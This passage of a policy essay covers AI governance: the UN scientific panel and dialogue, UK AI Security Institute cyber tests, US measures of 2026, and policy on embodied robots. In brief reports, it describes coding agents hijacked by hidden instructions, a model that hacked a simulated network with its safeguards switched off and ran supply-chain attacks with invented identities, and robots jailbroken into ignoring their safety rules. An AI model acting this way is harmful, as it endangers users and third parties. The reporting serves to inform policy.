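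Negotiators tightened the limit to non-military AI as they revised the text. In an early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" only described an earlier agreement on digital technology. By 24 June, a United Nations draft focused the resolution itself on non-military AI. A 17 July draft extended the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue would do. These changes show that negotiators excluded military AI on purpose, though the drafts don't identify which governments wanted this.

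Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe "a clear separation" at the UN between military and civilian AI. They write that states had long discussed military AI "through the lens of autonomous weapon systems" and began to give more attention to other military uses in 2023. In 2024, 73 states sent the Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons. Only 31 sent views the following year, when he asked about other military uses of AI.

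Bruun and colleagues infer that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or are better able to discuss them. This is some of the best evidence that a decade of talks on one kind of weapon left governments less prepared for other military software. It is not conclusive, because the later request covered a newer subject and some states may not have had time to form a view.

The same study contains evidence that the weapons talks helped. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026. It chose Geneva over New York, and Bruun and colleagues think states wanted to use the expertise built up there during the weapons talks.

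The scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, first met on 3 March 2026. The panel warned in a preliminary report on 1 July that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI could do. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

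The panel described software agents as a "governance step change" because they act as well as answer. It thought existing institutions, designed for unchanging models and human-supervised software, did not suit agents that can cause harm when no identifiable person is in charge. It also doubted that human review of every step would improve results, and preferred to reserve it for uncertain cases and ethical judgements. In one study it cited, attackers got coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

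The panel attributed slow regulation to an "evidence dilemma." Policymakers need evidence before they act, but AI develops so quickly that the evidence may arrive too late. The panel's explanation did not refer to robots, and the dilemma would slow the governance of new software even without robot films.

Governments discussed the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The programme combined speeches by governments with discussions that were also open to companies, researchers and campaigners, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The dialogue cannot make binding rules and meets for no more than two days a year. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that by November the new co-chairs were planning the next dialogue. It will take place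 in New York in May 2027, and the co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance.

A bank, a criminal and an army can all use the same language model. The panel can assess the bank's and the criminal's use but not the army's. It also regards malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate where the military is concerned. The CCW agreed only in November 2026 to develop an unspecified instrument on autonomous weapons. The two bodies' work isn't divided between robots and software, since the panel can study a civilian robot but not a military chatbot.

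### Tests of cyberattacks and the American measures of 2026

The dangers governments named at Bletchley have become easier to measure. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built, in which the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, poorly defended network only in April.

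According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore indicate what the model can do, but not what a member of the public could do with the released version. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

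In an earlier set of simulations, GPT-6 Astra invented identities and put malicious code into shared software projects. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that no real systems were involved. Both sets of tests concern harm an AI could do without a body. The institute can tell ministers about such results, but the government set it up without the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

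The United States took stronger action, but through executive orders rather than a new law. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 a new executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly does not require a licence.

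On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis by the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check which dangers officials look for. But the government has shown it can take a software-only system off the market within days, without waiting for Congress.

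### Which rules reach software agents

A software agent usually combines a general-purpose model with a program that lets it use tools, such as a web browser. Most of the new measures apply to the model, so they reach agents indirectly.

| Measure | Legal force | How it reaches software agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | Developers of the riskiest models must consider what the model could do with tools |
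| California's law on the most capable models | Binding since January 2026 | Developers must plan for serious crimes and cyberattacks by unsupervised models |
| British institute's tests | No power to block a release at its creation | Staff test models as agents |
| US framework of June 2026 | Voluntary | Officials can examine a model before customers build agents on it |
| US export-control action of June 2026 | Binding on Anthropic for nearly three weeks | Agents could not run on the two withdrawn models |
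| UN panel and dialogue | None | Experts and governments discuss civilian agents |

The AI Act also allows the Commission to consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model has fewer duties. It must generally make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. If the agent does something like sort job applications, the company will also have to meet the rules for high-risk systems once those rules apply.

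None of the measures in the table limits how long an agent may run without supervision. The UN panel found that human oversight was not yet a measurable requirement with clear expectations about when a person must step in and whether they can undo what the agent has done. Diplomats have argued over similar questions about autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

### How long each set of rules took

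If the robot image had permanently directed lawmakers towards machines with bodies, we would expect them to have regulated autonomous weapons before general-purpose models. The table compares the time from an organised warning to a binding rule for each, though the result depends heavily on the choice of warning and rule.

| Subject | Warning | Binding rule | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Scientists found ICRAC, September 2009 | Pentagon directive, November 2012 | 3 years 2 months |
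| Autonomous weapons | Scientists found ICRAC, September 2009 | EU law on defence funding, April 2021 | 11 years 7 months |
| Autonomous weapons | Scientists found ICRAC, September 2009 | International treaty | None after 17 years |
| General-purpose models | Letter asking for a pause, March 2023 | Chinese rules on generative AI, August 2023 | 5 months |
| General-purpose models | Letter asking for a pause, March 2023 | EU duties apply, August 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
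| Advanced AI in general | Open letter on beneficial AI, January 2015 | EU duties apply, August 2025 | 10 years 7 months |

The two early rules on weapons are narrow. The Pentagon's directive binds only the Pentagon, which can change it. The EU law bars the European Defence Fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without meaningful human control, but member states may still build them with their own money. China's rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and mostly concern content, including false information, discrimination and threats to the state.

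Rules for software-only AI have therefore come faster than rules for killer robots on most comparisons. China regulated general-purpose models less than a year after they came into wide use, and the EU did so in less than three. Lawmakers who could think only of robots would not have acted that quickly, so any delay the robot image caused had ended by about 2023. The speed of these rules is much weaker evidence about the years before 2022, when officials could have prepared for such models but mostly did not. Counting from 2015 instead of 2023 adds eight years to the response time, and the figures alone do not show whether officials were distracted by robots in those years or were reasonably waiting for the technology to exist.

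The two subjects also differ in ways unrelated to the robot image. Voters use chatbots at work and at home, whereas few people have seen an autonomous weapon. Companies sell general-purpose models across borders, so a government can set conditions for access to its market. Many businesses would also prefer one set of rules to several. Autonomous weapons are sold mainly to armed forces, and the governments that would have to accept a ban often want to buy them.

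The procedures differ too. The EU can pass a law over the objections of a few members, but one state can block a decision under the CCW. Another treaty would be a fairer comparison, such as the binding convention on AI that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened for signature in September 2024. That convention excludes national defence.

Whether an AI system is military predicts how it is regulated better than whether it has a body. Militaries and their governments have kept both robots and software largely out of binding rules, and no treaty specifically limits autonomous drones or programs that recommend targets. In civilian life, EU law imposes duties on developers of language models, and Britain passed a law on self-driving vehicles in 2024.

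### Whether policy now neglects robots

In 2025, Jared Perlo and colleagues reversed the usual complaint, arguing in *Embodied AI* that policymakers "have thus far neglected" the governance of AI systems with bodies. They meant civilian robots that use a language model to reason, such as a home helper that can unpack groceries it has never seen before. People have already tricked such robots into ignoring their safety instructions, much as they do with chatbots, but a robot that ignores them can also hit someone.

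Their largest concern was certification. A self-driving car usually stays on roads, so regulators know roughly where to test it. A robot that moves between homes, shops and schools has no such limits. Laboratories that check locks and materials are also not equipped to judge how it makes decisions. The EU's 2023 regulation on machinery requires a machine to stay within its "defined task and movement space", which is hard to apply to a robot sold as able to do anything around the house.

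Perlo and colleagues also found few reliable tests of how safely these robots behave, although researchers have many for chatbots. Rules on monitoring robots after their sale were unclear. The machinery regulation requires companies to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. Perlo and colleagues call this contradictory, but keeping the data for a year would satisfy both. They also recommend a recorder like an aircraft's black box, which the roboticists who met in Genoa had proposed in 2006.

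Liability is uncertain when one company makes the robot, another updates its software and someone else gives it an instruction. Article 22 of the GDPR can entitle a person to human intervention in an automated decision, but that is of little use while a security robot is blocking their way in a corridor. The paper found hardly any policy on robots that replace manual workers or on people who become attached to robots.

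The evidence that policymakers have neglected robots is mixed. Perlo and colleagues rated how well existing policy covered 12 risks from ordinary robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents. They found a serious lack of policy on the same five risks for all three: lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power, emotional attachment and social upheaval. Coverage was worse for vehicles than for software only on misinformation. For physical harm, they found a good deal of law on vehicles, drones and industrial machines, but little rulemaking for software agents. Their ratings suggest that policymakers have neglected the wider effects of AI more than they have neglected robots.

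The paper referred to policymakers around the world but examined only the United States, the EU and Britain. It predicted that China, which makes many of the robots, would produce some of the most comprehensive rules. It also said regulators might sensibly start with software because small batteries, limited on-board computing power and a restricted range of motion hold robots back, giving their makers more time to make them safe.

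The response has been modest. The international standards body ISO announced in May 2025 that it would write a standard for humanoid robots, but its standards are voluntary. The EU's machinery regulation, which legislators passed before the paper appeared, is due to apply from January 2027. Perlo and colleagues also wanted the UN's new panel and dialogue to take up the social effects of robots. The panel's July 2026 report focused mainly on general-purpose systems, though it raised concerns about AI toys and children's emotional development. The panel's list of possible future briefs includes child safety, the environment, space, courts and financial markets, but not robots.
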